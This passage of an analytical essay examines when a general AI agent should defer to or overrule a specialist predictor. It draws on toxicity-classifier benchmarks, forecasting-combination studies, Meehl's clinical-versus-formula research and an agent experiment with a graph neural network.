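| New clusters | 0.46 | 0.442 |

The score is PR-AUC, which is higher when a model ranks toxic molecules nearer the top of its list. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores the share of molecules that are toxic, which averages about 0.22 over these tasks. So the conventional models lost nearly half of their advantage over guessing when tested on the new clusters instead of the random split. In the random split, the 1% of molecules they ranked as most dangerous typically included 13 times as many toxic ones as a random sample of the same size would, compared with 6.4 times as many in the new clusters.

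The average hides large differences between tasks. On the new clusters, the best model for each task ranked a random positive above a random negative 86% of the time for a test of mitochondrial damage, 85% for blocking hERG, a heart channel, and 67% for one test of interference with the androgen receptor. All three tasks held out clusters the same way, so a single distance rule would reject good predictions on some tasks and accept poor ones on others.

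For the Ames test, the best conventional model had a ranking score of 78% on the new clusters. If its scores for mutagens and for non-mutagens follow bell curves of equal width, its sensitivity and specificity are each about 0.71. A flag would then raise the agent's credence from 0.30 to 0.51. The running example uses 0.60 for both sensitivity and specificity, which corresponds to a ranking score of only 64%. That assumption is more pessimistic than this benchmark and closer to the result for the androgen receptor test.

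When most molecules in a dataset are active, PR-AUC can make a model's drop in performance on new clusters look small. On EGFR, the best model's PR-AUC fell only from 0.992 on the random split to 0.955 on the new clusters, but 79% of the molecules in that dataset are active, so guessing would score 0.79. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1, the model fell from 0.96 to 0.79.

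A prediction can also be wrong when the molecule is close to the training data. In the random split, most test molecules had close relatives in the training set, and the toxicity models still averaged only 0.635. Part of the shortfall comes from errors in the test labels, since laboratory results such as those of the Ames test are sometimes wrong. Measuring the domain well can't remove these errors, and ACD/Labs's formulation, that a valid model is reliable throughout its domain, doesn't allow for them.

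The average toxicity score of the rules that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote from general chemical knowledge fell by 0.052 between the random split and the new clusters, compared with 0.193 for the conventional models. Principles seem to transfer to new conditions better than practice does. Ballantyne describes a similar result from an experiment in which schoolboys in Cincinnati fired a BB gun at a target under water. Some had first learned how water bends light, and when the experimenters changed the depth of the target, those boys needed fewer shots to hit it than the others did.

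Yet the conventional models still scored higher in the new clusters, at 0.442 against 0.329 for the written rules. An agent that took "defer only inside the domain" to mean "trust yourself outside it" would have done worse on these tasks. A specialist becomes less accurate outside its domain, but that doesn't make the general model any better. The test was harsh on the general models, but it shows that a specialist can still be the better predictor outside its domain.

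These comparisons show that a model does worse on a group of distant molecules than on a group of close ones, but they don't show how well a particular molecule's distance predicts the error on that molecule. Two molecules with a similarity of 0.46 to their nearest neighbours may carry very different risks of error. An agent judging a single molecule can use the group figures as a starting estimate of the classifier's error rates, then adjust it with whatever else is known about the molecule.

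### Which cases count as similar

Every molecule belongs to many groups. The agent's molecule might be grouped with other drug candidates, with compounds that have a nitro group, or with the dozen test molecules closest to it by fingerprint, and the classifier's accuracy may differ across these groups. Statisticians call the choice among them the reference class problem. A narrower group resembles the case more closely but contains fewer examples, and there is no formula for choosing the right one from the data alone.

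Suppose the developers' test set held 400 molecules, on which the classifier had its usual sensitivity of 0.85 and false-alarm rate of 0.10. Twelve of them closely resemble the agent's molecule, and the classifier flagged both of the mutagens among the twelve and four of the ten non-mutagens. After a flag, the agent's credence that its molecule is a mutagen would be 0.78 based on all 400 molecules, but 0.52 based on the twelve. The second figure is sensitive to single results because the sample is so small, and one fewer false alarm would raise it to 0.59.

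The agent can use both records by treating the broad one as a number of extra cases. If that number is 20, the false-alarm rate becomes (4 + 20 × 0.10)/(10 + 20), or 0.20, and the sensitivity becomes (2 + 20 × 0.85)/(2 + 20), or 0.86. The credence after a flag is then 0.65. It would be 0.56 if the broad record counted as only five cases, and 0.74 if it counted as 100. The agent can base this weight on how much the classifier's error rates varied between groups of molecules in the past. The more they varied, the less the broad record should count.

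The share of mutagens needs its own reference class, because it can change even when the classifier's error rates stay the same. In the Ames dataset that Guo and Ding used, 54.5% of the molecules are mutagens, so a flag is correct far more often there than on a mix like the Japanese one. If a developer reports only the share of flags that were correct on the benchmark, that figure will be misleading for most new chemicals.

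A general model has enough background knowledge to describe almost any molecule as typical or exceptional, so whenever it disagrees with the classifier's prediction, it can find a class of molecules on which the classifier did badly. To prevent this, it should choose the class, and how much weight to give the classifier's overall record, before calling the classifier. Deciding in advance to use the twelve nearest test molecules will sometimes produce a poor class, but the choice can't depend on whether the classifier agreed with the model.

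## What a general model knows that the specialist does not

A general model's opinion should count alongside a specialist's output only to the extent that it adds information the specialist lacks. Otherwise, it is a noisier reading of evidence the specialist has already used. Researchers can measure how often the general model has such information and how useful it is.

### Elga's rule for an advisor who lacks your facts

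Elga imagines that you have been secretly seeding the clouds for rain. Your weather forecaster doesn't know this, and she puts the chance of rain at 5%. Copying her would be a mistake, because the seeding makes rain much more likely. Ignoring her would also be a mistake, because she understands the weather better than you do. Your probability should be roughly what hers would be if someone told her about the seeding. In Elga's terms, you treat her as a guru. If X is your extra information, the condition is

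P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H | X).

This differs from the expert condition only in the X on the right. You supply the fact, and the forecaster judges what it means for the chance of rain.

With a human forecaster you can pick up the phone. A mutagenicity classifier accepts a molecular structure and nothing else, so it has no P′(H | X) when X is a published test on a sister compound. Bayes' rule shows which piece is missing:

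odds given X = classifier's odds × likelihood ratio of X.

The first factor comes from the classifier's record, and the agent has to supply the second. If a test on a sister compound would by itself raise the probability that a molecule is a mutagen from the 14.4% base rate to the agent's 0.30, the test has a likelihood ratio of 2.55. For a flagged molecule, it raises the probability from the classifier's 0.59 to 0.78, as before. A fragment already reflected in the classifier's prediction has a ratio of about 1, so the probability stays at 0.59.

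So the guru rule gives the preemptionist's answer for one kind of X and the total evidence answer for another. But it works less well with a classifier than with the forecaster. The agent treated the forecaster as a guru in order to rely on her judgement of what the seeding means, whereas with a classifier it has to judge for itself how much a sister compound's result matters.

### How much chemical knowledge is worth

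Akke and colleagues measured the value of a general model's background knowledge by taking it away. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 seven search problems for which most of the answers were already on record. Two were about proteins, two about chemical reactions, and one each about short peptides, metal catalysts and molecules for solar cells. One problem was to find the best of 1,728 combinations of base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature. In each of ten rounds, the model chose three to ten experiments and the researchers looked up the results.

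The models worked from three versions of each prompt. The first gave the real names of the ingredients and their chemical properties. The second kept most of the properties but replaced the names with labels such as "ligand_1". The third removed all the chemistry, so the model chose between options like "Lamborghini" and "birch". The underlying results were the same in all three, so any difference in performance comes from what the model knows.

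In this experiment, knowing the chemistry helped about as much as one more batch of data, though the interval for that estimate includes zero. Versions with and without real names often gave similar scores, which suggests that the models were mostly reasoning from the listed properties. The models beat the best statistical method on the solar-cell molecules and the peptides but did worse than it on the other problems. No set-up decisively beat the average statistical method across the seven problems.

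Chemical knowledge sometimes led the models to worse choices. In one reaction the best ligand, a molecule that attaches to the metal catalyst, was CgMe-PPh. X-Phos is the famous choice for such reactions, and a Google Scholar search pairing it with palladium returns 2,600 results, against 13 for CgMe-PPh. With the chemistry hidden, GPT-5.4 picked CgMe-PPh in 48.5% of its selections. With the real names in the prompt, it picked CgMe-PPh in 5.6% and X-Phos in 63.3%. Qwen3.5 showed a similar pattern, but the other three models did not. X-Phos's reputation is deserved in general, but it was a bad guide to this reaction. An agent that overrules a specialist because "the literature favours" an option may also be relying on how well known that option is.

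An eighth dataset, on crystals called perovskites, had the opposite problem. When the models were given the real names, every one of them proposed one of the three best candidates, out of about 190, in its first batch. This stopped when the names were hidden. Akke and colleagues dropped the dataset because the models evidently remembered the answers. A correctly remembered result would be very useful to a working chemist, and it is the kind of X that a classifier can't take as input. But when chemists are looking for something new, most of the answers they need haven't been published.

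Akke and colleagues also let the models call the statistical method as a tool, which gave them its predictions and uncertainty estimates for each candidate. This did not reliably improve their scores with any version of the prompt. The models tended to choose experiments close to those already listed in the prompt, and the tool only partly corrected this. An agent that has both its own knowledge and a specialist's output also needs to be able to combine them.

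### The Martingale test

A model could misuse its knowledge by keeping its initial beliefs and ignoring the data, or by dropping those beliefs as soon as any data arrived. The Martingale test distinguishes these two errors.

The test relies on the fact that a rational agent can't expect the next piece of evidence to raise or lower its confidence on average. If it expected to be more confident tomorrow, it should already be more confident today. In the running example, the agent starts at 0.30. It expects a flag with probability 0.325, which would move it to 0.78, and a clearance with probability 0.675, which would move it to 0.07. The probability-weighted average of these two outcomes is 0.30.

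To apply the test, researchers fit a line to many updates, relating each change in belief to the belief before it. The slope should be zero. A positive slope means that strong beliefs tend to grow stronger whatever happens, so the agent is entrenched. A negative slope means that strong beliefs tend to weaken and weak ones to strengthen, which happens when an agent overreacts to each new result and then corrects itself.

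Akke and colleagues had a second language model read each reasoning trace and estimate how strongly the first model believed in each option. These estimates are noisy, and noise alone produces a negative slope, because an estimate that is too high by chance is usually followed by a lower one. They corrected for this and tested the correction on a simulated, perfectly rational agent, whose slope was −0.035 before the correction and 0.002 after.

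With the correction in place, all five models still overreacted, under every version of the prompt and on all six problems where the researchers could estimate beliefs. The first batch of results moved beliefs about three times as far as later batches did. Akke and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on forecasting and paper reviewing, where models that reasoned without new data drifted back towards their starting opinions. An agent that overreacts can lose useful knowledge after a few noisy measurements. They favour keeping the model's prior knowledge separate from the measurements, for instance by turning it into a score that a statistical method then combines with the data.

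### Which model predicts molecules better

Specialists are mostly more accurate than general models in direct comparisons. *Towards Generalist Models for Molecular Property Prediction* (Le, Dey and colleagues, 2026) compares two small language models, trained on 22 drug-related properties, with specialists including MapLight. *Multi-Granular Rationale-Guided Molecular LLM for Property Prediction* (Park, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compares a larger model, built on Llama 3.1 and trained on eight tasks, with seven specialists. The table gives some results from both papers. In its first five rows, the general model is Le and colleagues' Gemma-2-2B.

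| Property | Measure | Specialist | General model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage through gut cells | Error (lower is better) | 0.269 | 0.528 |
| Solubility | Error | 0.793 | 0.868 |
| Binding to blood proteins | Error | 7.654 | 7.459 |
| Share of an oral dose reaching the blood | Ranking (higher is better) | 0.751 | 0.793 |
| Blocking the liver enzyme CYP2D6 | Ranking | 0.722 | 0.591 |
| Toxicity in clinical trials | Ranking | 0.891 | 0.738 |
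| Side effects | Ranking | 0.622 | 0.633 |

The general models' wins are narrow. On oral dosing, Gemma's lead is only slightly larger than the variation in its score between runs, which was about 0.033. On side effects, the lead is smaller than the variation between runs. Park and colleagues also tested five chemistry language models without further training, and none scored above 0.53 on predicting toxicity in clinical trials, where guessing scores 0.5.

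These are small models, and GPT-6 Astra did much better against chemistry models in the tests with 60 examples. In *The limits of bio-molecular modeling with large language models*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, and found the same split by type of question. The models coped with several yes-or-no tasks but did badly on difficult numerical ones. Giving two of them computational tools improved their results most on the numerical tasks. All 13 are now well behind the frontier, so the split between task types is a better guide to current models than the scores are.

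Another way to get around the classifier's fixed inputs is to move its knowledge into the general model, which isn't limited to them. Le and colleagues trained a decision tree for each property, wrote it out as nested if-then rules about chemical groups, and put the rules in the language model's prompt. This improved accuracy on 19 of the 22 tasks. On absorption through the gut, the tree alone scored 0.729, Gemma alone 0.820, and Gemma with the tree's rules 0.953. The tree and Gemma evidently held different information, though part of the gain may come from the prompt also listing the chemical groups in the molecule.

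Park and colleagues tried something similar with a stronger specialist, a Mole-BERT network. They worked out which parts of each molecule pushed the network's prediction up or down, and gave the language model a ranked list of them. The resulting model beat Mole-BERT on two of the eight tasks. On the other six, a user would have done better to take Mole-BERT's prediction directly. The language model received this list without the prediction itself, so the study isn't quite a test of combining predictions.

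There is also some evidence about what general models look for when they judge mutagenicity from a structure. Guo and Ding added patterns from training data to their general models' rules, and the mutagenicity patterns included nitro groups and clusters of aromatic rings. A classifier fitted to Ames results would learn the same warning signs.

### A worse forecaster can still help

Ranking models by accuracy shows which one an agent should use if it can use only one, but not whether the weaker model would improve the stronger one. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) calls the gain from replacing one model with another "replacement advantage" and the gain from combining them "combination value". It shows that a model can be a worse replacement for another and still improve its predictions when the two are combined.

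Let g be the specialist's probability, f the general model's, and y the outcome, which is 1 or 0. The disagreement is d = f − g, and the specialist's error is e = g − y. A blend that moves a fraction λ of the way from the specialist to the general model has an expected squared error of

E[e²] + 2λE[de] + λ²E[d²].

This is lowest when

λ = −E[de] / E[d²],

and the improvement over the specialist alone is then E[de]² / E[d²]. The general model's accuracy appears nowhere on its own. What matters is E[de], which is negative if the general model tends to be lower than the specialist when the specialist is too high, and higher when it is too low. (The λ here is the agent's own weight from the correlated-error formula, written in terms of disagreement.)

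In the earlier example, a calibrated classifier gave each of 100 molecules a probability of 0.80. Of the 40 with a relative that had tested negative, 60% were mutagenic, against 93% of the other 60. One agent has read the literature but is far too sceptical, and assigns 0.30 to the 40 and 0.50 to the 60. Its Brier score is 0.282, worse than answering 0.5 every time, while the classifier scores 0.160. The best blend still gives this agent a weight of 0.10 and improves the score to 0.158. A second agent assigns 0.70 to every molecule and scores 0.170, almost as good as the classifier. Its best weight is zero because it is always 0.10 below the classifier, whether the classifier is too high or too low.

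Tiwari and colleagues tested the idea on 4,974 settled yes-or-no questions that already had a forecast from a prediction market, a crowd of forecasters or a set of simple statistical models. Four open language models answered from the question, its date and its resolution rules, without searching the web or seeing the existing forecast. The best of them had a Brier score of 0.0946, 25% worse than the existing forecasts' 0.0757. Combining the existing forecasts with those of all four models, using weights fitted only to questions already resolved at the time, lowered the score to 0.0732, an improvement of 3.35% (interval 1.8% to 4.9%).

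| Source of the existing forecast | Questions | Existing forecast alone | Blend | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INFER (forecasting crowd) | 601 | 0.0716 | 0.0668 | 6.7% |
| Manifold (play-money market) | 1,037 | 0.0731 | 0.0694 | 5.1% |
| Statistical models, US economic data | 214 | 0.1678 | 0.1600 | 4.7% |
| Polymarket (real-money market) | 1,904 | 0.0601 | 0.0597 | 0.6% |
| Statistical models, share prices | 95 | 0.2418 | 0.2415 | 0.1% |

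The statistical models in the table are the closest to a specialist predictor. They extrapolate an economic series without information about what it measures, which a language model has. For share prices, that information added almost nothing.

The language models also got less weight where more people had contributed to the existing forecast. Their combined weight averaged 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation, and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. If a market put an interest-rate cut at 70% and all four models put it at 55%, the combined forecast before the final recalibration would be 67% in a market with few participants and 69.6% in one with many. The price in the busier market probably already reflects most of the models' information, although the study can't rule out other explanations.

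A later test on 1,173 new questions found a gain of similar size, but its interval included zero. The models also made their forecasts after the events. The researchers required each model's training data to end at least 31 days before the question's date, but some outcomes could still have leaked in.

### Forecasts with and without new information

The language models in that study could use only what they had learned in training. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, that searches the news before it forecasts. On 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets, the system scored 0.1258 and the market price scored 0.1106, where lower is better. Combining the two with a kind of average beat the market alone, so the weaker forecaster again had information that was missing from the price.

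Alur and colleagues also separated the effects of news and of the market price on 76 easier market questions:

| What the forecast used | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Language model only | 0.116 |
| Language model with the market price | 0.103 |
| Market price only | 0.096 |
| Language model with news search | 0.085 |
| Language model with news search and the market price | 0.075 |

Without search, the language model that saw the price did worse than the price itself. It had little to add but adjusted the number anyway. With search, it had recent news and improved on the price by a wide margin. The sample is small, and a search engine can leak the outcome of a past event, as an estimated 1.65% of results did. But the pattern fits the crux well. Tiwari and colleagues got a small gain from models that couldn't search by fitting how much weight to give them. In Alur and colleagues' test, the model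 without search saw the price and set its own weight, apparently too high.

Some sources add nothing, even when they are nearly as accurate as the one they would supplement. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) compares a statistical model of Italian football with bookmakers' final odds on 2,660 matches. The model picked the right result 53.4% of the time and the odds 54.8%. The best blend of the two scored the same as the odds alone to four decimal places. The paper recommends that researchers report the blend's fitted weight as their headline result, because such close accuracy figures would wrongly suggest that the model adds useful information.

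*Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) compares 16 influenza markets from January to May 2026 with FluSight, an ensemble of dedicated flu models. The best combination of the two gave the markets a weight of zero by both Brier score and log score, so in this sample the markets added nothing to the specialist forecast. The researchers chose that weight on the same events they scored, which should favor the markets if anything, but 16 markets is a small sample.

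Another choice is whether to show the general model the specialist's output before it forms its own view. Tiwari and colleagues found that showing their models the existing forecast first cut the combination value by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) reports that giving the model the market price as a prior and asking it to revise that price using relevant text produced better-calibrated forecasts than ordinary prompting. These findings are compatible because a model with fresh evidence can use the price as a starting point, while a model with only its own opinion tends to abandon that opinion when it sees a forecast.

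### Measuring the overlap for one tool

Measuring the correlation between a tool's errors and the general model's, task by task on cases with known answers, would settle the crux for that tool. For the mutagenicity classifier, the agent would record how likely it thinks each test molecule is to be mutagenic before calling the tool, and a laboratory would supply the Ames results. Those results should be unpublished, as the Japanese institute's were, because otherwise the agent might recall them, as the models recalled the perovskites.

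A test that averages over all molecules could easily miss the effect. Tiwari and colleagues used nearly 5,000 questions to estimate a gain of 0.0025, with a margin of error of about 0.0012. With 200 molecules and similar variation, the margin would be about 0.006, more than twice the gain. A laboratory running the smaller test could find no gain and wrongly conclude that the agent's opinion is useless for every molecule.

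It makes more sense to split the cases by what the agent knows. In one group, the agent has only the structure, and its errors should correlate closely with the classifier's. In the other, it has found a test on a related compound or some other fact that the classifier can't take as input. In the example of 100 molecules, an agent that knew the true rate for each group would score 0.133 against the classifier's 0.160, a gain that would show up clearly in 200 cases. Akke and colleagues' method of stripping the prompt would then help find the source of the gain. If the agent's contribution disappears when the researchers hide the molecule's name and the literature but leave the structure, its value came from what it had read.

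Few tools will have hundreds of test cases for every kind of evidence. Tiwari and colleagues address this by combining the weight fitted to one source with the weight fitted to all sources, which counts as 50 extra cases. With fewer than 150 settled cases overall, their system returns the existing forecast unchanged. An agent can combine a classifier's narrow and broad records in the same way as the two weights.

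## Whether a general model can tell when to overrule

An agent may know things a specialist doesn't and still be bad at deciding when to overrule it. The extra knowledge helps only if the agent uses it in cases where the specialist is wrong, and the agent has to pick those cases before anyone knows the answers. Much of the practical argument for full deference rests on the claim that neither people nor models pick them well. Psychologists have studied this claim since the 1950s, with a clinician as the general model and a statistical formula as the specialist.

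### Broken legs

Paul Meehl's 1957 paper *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* contains the best-known example of a justified overruling. Suppose a formula uses a professor's age, academic field and introversion score to estimate a 0.90 probability that he will go to the cinema tonight. If his doctor then reports that he has just broken his leg, nobody would stick with the formula. It has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that the sample used to build it may not have contained one.

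Meehl meant the broken-leg example as a warning, because a broken leg has four features that most reasons for overruling lack. The table compares it with two reasons an agent might have for rejecting a mutagenicity classifier's prediction.

| Feature | Broken leg | Ames test already done on this molecule | Argument that bulky groups shield a nitro group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact is easy to verify | An X-ray shows it | The laboratory report shows it | The structure shows the bulky groups but not how well they shield |
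| It nearly settles the question | Very few people with a fresh break go out | Laboratories agree on about 85% of repeat tests | Some shielded compounds may still cause mutations |
| Other facts about the case don't change its effect | It keeps shy and sociable people at home alike | True for most molecules | The rest of the molecule may matter a lot |
| It needs no doubtful theory | Everyday experience is enough | The test defines the question | It needs a theory of how bacterial enzymes reach the group |

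An agent that has the laboratory result should normally prefer it to the classifier's verdict. The shielding argument may be good chemistry, but it is much weaker than the laboratory result on all four counts. Meehl concluded that we should use our heads instead of the formula when the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise "very, very seldom". A language model can describe almost any molecule as exceptional, so these four features are a better guide for it than the fluency of its own explanation.

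### Formulas against experts

In the same paper, Meehl counted 27 studies that compared clinicians with formulas. The formula was clearly better in 17, about equal in 10, and worse in none. Later reviews have found the same tendency, with a few exceptions. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) pooled 136 studies and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians in 6% to 16%. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White et al., 2006) reviewed 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners. In the studies that met its strictest criteria, formulas were 13% more accurate.

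Most of these studies compare clinicians and formulas working separately, so they measure what Tiwari and colleagues call replacement advantage. They can't by themselves settle whether clinicians should be allowed to correct a formula.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, report that when a clinician and a formula used identical data, the formula always predicted better. It usually predicted better even when the clinician had all of the formula's data and more. In one Pennsylvania study, interviewers rated prisoners who were up for parole, and none of their ratings predicted the prisoners' behavior over the following year (the largest correlation was 0.06). A formula using three facts from the prisoners' records had a correlation of 0.22. That is still weak, but it is better than the interviewers did with access to background facts of this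 kind.

In a study of Hodgkin's disease, from a time when it was still fatal, pathologists scored biopsy slides on nine features they considered relevant, then rated overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula combining their nine scores modestly predicted survival. The pathologists had picked up useful information from the slides but failed to use it in their overall ratings.

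The exceptions come mostly from medicine. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (2006) pools 12 studies in which physicians and scoring systems predicted, within 24 hours of admission, which patients would die. The physicians were better at telling survivors from non-survivors. Their diagnostic odds ratio, which compares how often a predictor forecasts death for patients who die and for patients who live, was 1.92 times that of the scoring systems, with an interval from 1.19 to 3.08. Dawes and colleagues discuss an earlier case of this kind and suggest that the doctors, who had examined the patients, noticed signs that the scoring system did not take as input. They advise adding such signs to the formula. An agent with a fixed classifier can rarely do this, so it has to decide how much the extra signs should count.

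### People who may change the formula's answer

A few experiments tested overruling directly by showing people a formula's answer and letting them try to improve on it. In the ones Dawes and colleagues review, people did worse than the formula alone. In one experiment, researchers asked volunteers which of several baseball players had won an award, and told them, correctly, that a simple rule about team standings picked the winner 70% of the time. Always following the rule would have given 14 right answers, but both experts and non-experts averaged fewer. The experts did worse than the non-experts, apparently because they used the rule less often.

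Dawes and colleagues explain this by splitting a person's judgements into three parts. The first is random, so the same person would judge the same case differently on another day. The second follows a simple weighted sum of the facts, much like a formula. The third, which people would call intuition, is consistent but does not fit any weighted sum. Studies have repeatedly found that only the weighted-sum part correlates with what happens. If intuition is what makes someone depart from the formula, then the departures contain no information about when the formula is wrong. This argument covers only intuition about facts the formula also uses, so it does not apply to a fact the formula lacks, such as a broken leg.

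Bail decisions have much higher stakes than a baseball quiz. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large American city. An algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime, and recommends release or detention. The judge decides, and often goes against the recommendation. The judges' accuracy is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the courts assign defendants to judges almost at random, so outcomes under lenient judges show roughly how the defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved. The study used this to compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge who preferred to release more people would not count as inaccurate for that reason.

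Letting the judges overrule the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, about 15% above the usual rate. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had overruled it at random.

The good judges are hard to recognise from outside. They overruled about as often as the bad ones, at similar risk scores, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They were no more experienced, though they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and the worse ones put more on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone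 else had committed a serious violent offence while on release. The study covers only one city and one kind of decision, but it cites similar results elsewhere. For example, hiring managers who often overruled a recommendation made worse hires, and most departures from a guideline for treating irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification.

Meehl's proposal would have identified the clinicians with good judgment. Clinicians would state how confident they were in each prediction before anyone knew the outcome. Researchers would then test how useful that confidence was by comparing each clinician's record with the formula's at each level of confidence. A clinician could overrule the formula only at the levels where their own record was better.

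Clinicians' confidence is a poor guide to when they are right. Miller, Spengler and Spengler (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making*, combined 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians and found a correlation of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.24. That is better than earlier writers had assumed, but too weak to help much. In the earlier example, the agent is right 70% of the time and the specialist 85%. If being in the more confident half of the agent's answers had a correlation of 0.15 with being right, the agent would be right on about 77% of that half and 63% of the rest. If the specialist is right 85% of the time in both halves, an agent that overrules it on the confident half lowers overall accuracy from 85% to 81%. This policy would raise accuracy only if the correlation exceeded about 0.33, although overruling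 on a smaller set of very confident answers might work better.

According to *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), language models' probabilities are often badly off, but their more confident predictions still tend to be more accurate. This pattern is stronger on tasks the model is already good at. A model's confidence is therefore least useful on the tasks where it most needs a specialist, so it should not use the same confidence threshold on every task to decide when to overrule one.

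### The arithmetic of overruling

Suppose an agent answers 10 of every 100 questions itself and leaves the rest to the specialist. The specialist would have been right on six of those ten, and the agent is right on five, so the system's accuracy falls by one percentage point. Because the agent intervenes rarely, the loss is small and easy to miss in a test of ordinary size.

The specialist was right on six of the ten questions and the agent on five, so both must have been right on at least one, where the agent's intervention made no difference. If there was exactly one such question, the agent corrected the specialist four times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one five times. *Beyond the Vote* (2026), which compares language models with a simple method that classifies each case by its nearest neighbours, calls these beneficial and harmful overrides. The gain in accuracy is the rate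 of beneficial overrides minus the rate of harmful ones. The earlier rule that the agent must be right in more than half of the disagreements holds for yes-or-no questions. With many possible answers, the required share can be lower because both may be wrong. An agent that is right in 30% of its disagreements improves accuracy if the specialist is right in only 20% of them.

*BaRe-Mem* (2026) gives a more general formula for an agent that decides case by case whether to consult another source. On question t, let a be the probability that consulting gives the right answer and o the probability that the agent's own reasoning does. Then, over N questions,

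accuracy = average of max(a, o) − (1/N) × sum of |a − o| over the wrongly sorted questions.

A wrongly sorted question is one where the agent picks the less accurate option. The accuracy lost grows with the gap between the two options and is almost zero when they are nearly equal.

An invented example shows how accurately an agent must sort questions to gain from overruling the specialist. Suppose that on 80 of 100 questions, the specialist is right 90% of the time and the agent 70%. On the other 20, the specialist is right 50% of the time and the agent 80%. Always following the specialist gives 82 right answers, and never following it gives 72. The table shows the agent's score if it missorts both kinds of question at the same rate.

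| Share of questions the agent sorts wrongly | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 88.0 |
| 10% | 85.8 |
| 25% | 82.5 |
| 27% | 82.1 |
| 50% | 77.0 |

An agent that sorts three quarters of the questions correctly gains half a point over always deferring. It must be this accurate because it should rarely overrule, so even a modest error rate on the other 80 questions produces many bad overrulings. For the same reason, most of a classifier's alarms are false when harmful molecules are rare.

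### An agent and its graph network

The paper-sorting experiment by Wang and Vemuri measured how much an agent loses by choosing badly. It used 169,000 papers linked by citations, each belonging to one of 40 subjects. The specialist was a graph neural network that classifies a paper from its text and the papers linked to it. Wang and Vemuri trained the network and then kept it fixed.

They compared four arrangements: an agent that could call the network, an agent that could instead look up the known subjects of up to ten linked papers, the network alone, and a language model given only the paper's title and abstract. They grouped the test papers by how many of each paper's linked papers shared its true subject, a number the agent never saw, and took equal numbers from each group. The results below are for the largest model they tested, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, on 250 papers per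 group.

| Linked papers on the same subject | Network alone | Agent with network | Agent with lookup | Model with text only | At least one agent answer right | Oracle gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 30% | 29% | 13% | 16% | 41% | 12 |
| 30% to 70% | 44% | 44% | 40% | 20% | 62% | 18 |
| 70% or more | 71% | 71% | 81% | 42% | 93% | 22 |

The agent with the network scored almost exactly the same as the network because it gave the same answer on nearly every paper. Its answers matched the same model's answers without tools only 17% to 37% of the time. For papers whose links mostly stay within one subject, a simple lookup of those links scored ten points higher than the network, but the agent still followed the network's answers.

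The oracle gap in the last column is the difference in accuracy between the agent with the network and an imaginary selector. For each paper, the selector picks a correct answer if the agent produced one with the network, with the lookup or with the text alone. The selector has to know the answer already, so no real agent could do this.

Besides a subject label and a confidence, the agent could ask the network's tool for an anomaly score. The instructions explained that a higher score meant the network was more likely to be wrong about the paper. The agent could make up to six calls, but in 83% of cases the 7-billion-parameter model made only one, read the label and answered without looking at the score. In those cases it had little basis for deciding whether to overrule the network.

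Wang and Vemuri tested models of four sizes and found that larger ones deferred more. The smallest could barely call the tool. The others agreed with the network 60% of the time at 1.5 billion parameters, 97% at 3 billion and 98% at 7 billion. Disagreeing more often hurt the 1.5-billion model, which scored 12 to 28 points below the network. Between 3 and 7 billion parameters, the oracle gap for the best-connected papers grew from 12 points to 22. The 7-billion model could make better use of the lookup and the text, so it lost more by following the network.

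### How much better selection could recover

Part of any oracle gap is luck. If three people answer a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, each is right half the time, but at least one of them is right 87.5% of the time. A perfect selector would beat each of them by 37.5 points, and judgement could recover none of that gap. Luck matters less with 40 possible subjects, but the gap is still the most that judgement could gain.

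Wang and Vemuri tried to close some of the gap with a gate, a rule outside the agent that decides which answer to use. If the papers linked to a given paper mostly shared one subject, the gate used the agent with the lookup. Otherwise, it used the agent with the network. In the best-connected group, this raised accuracy from 71% to 83%, closing more than half of the gap. But it lowered accuracy from 44% to 41% in the middle group and from 29% to 18% in the group with the fewest same-subject links. The average over all three groups fell slightly, from 48.1% to 47.5%.

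The gate fails because it checks only whether the linked papers agree with each other, not whether they agree with the paper in question. If a biology paper cites only computer science papers, its neighbours agree perfectly, and the lookup returns the wrong subject with high confidence. A toxicity agent that relied on similar compounds would make the same mistake with a molecule that differs from a uniform family by one unusual group.

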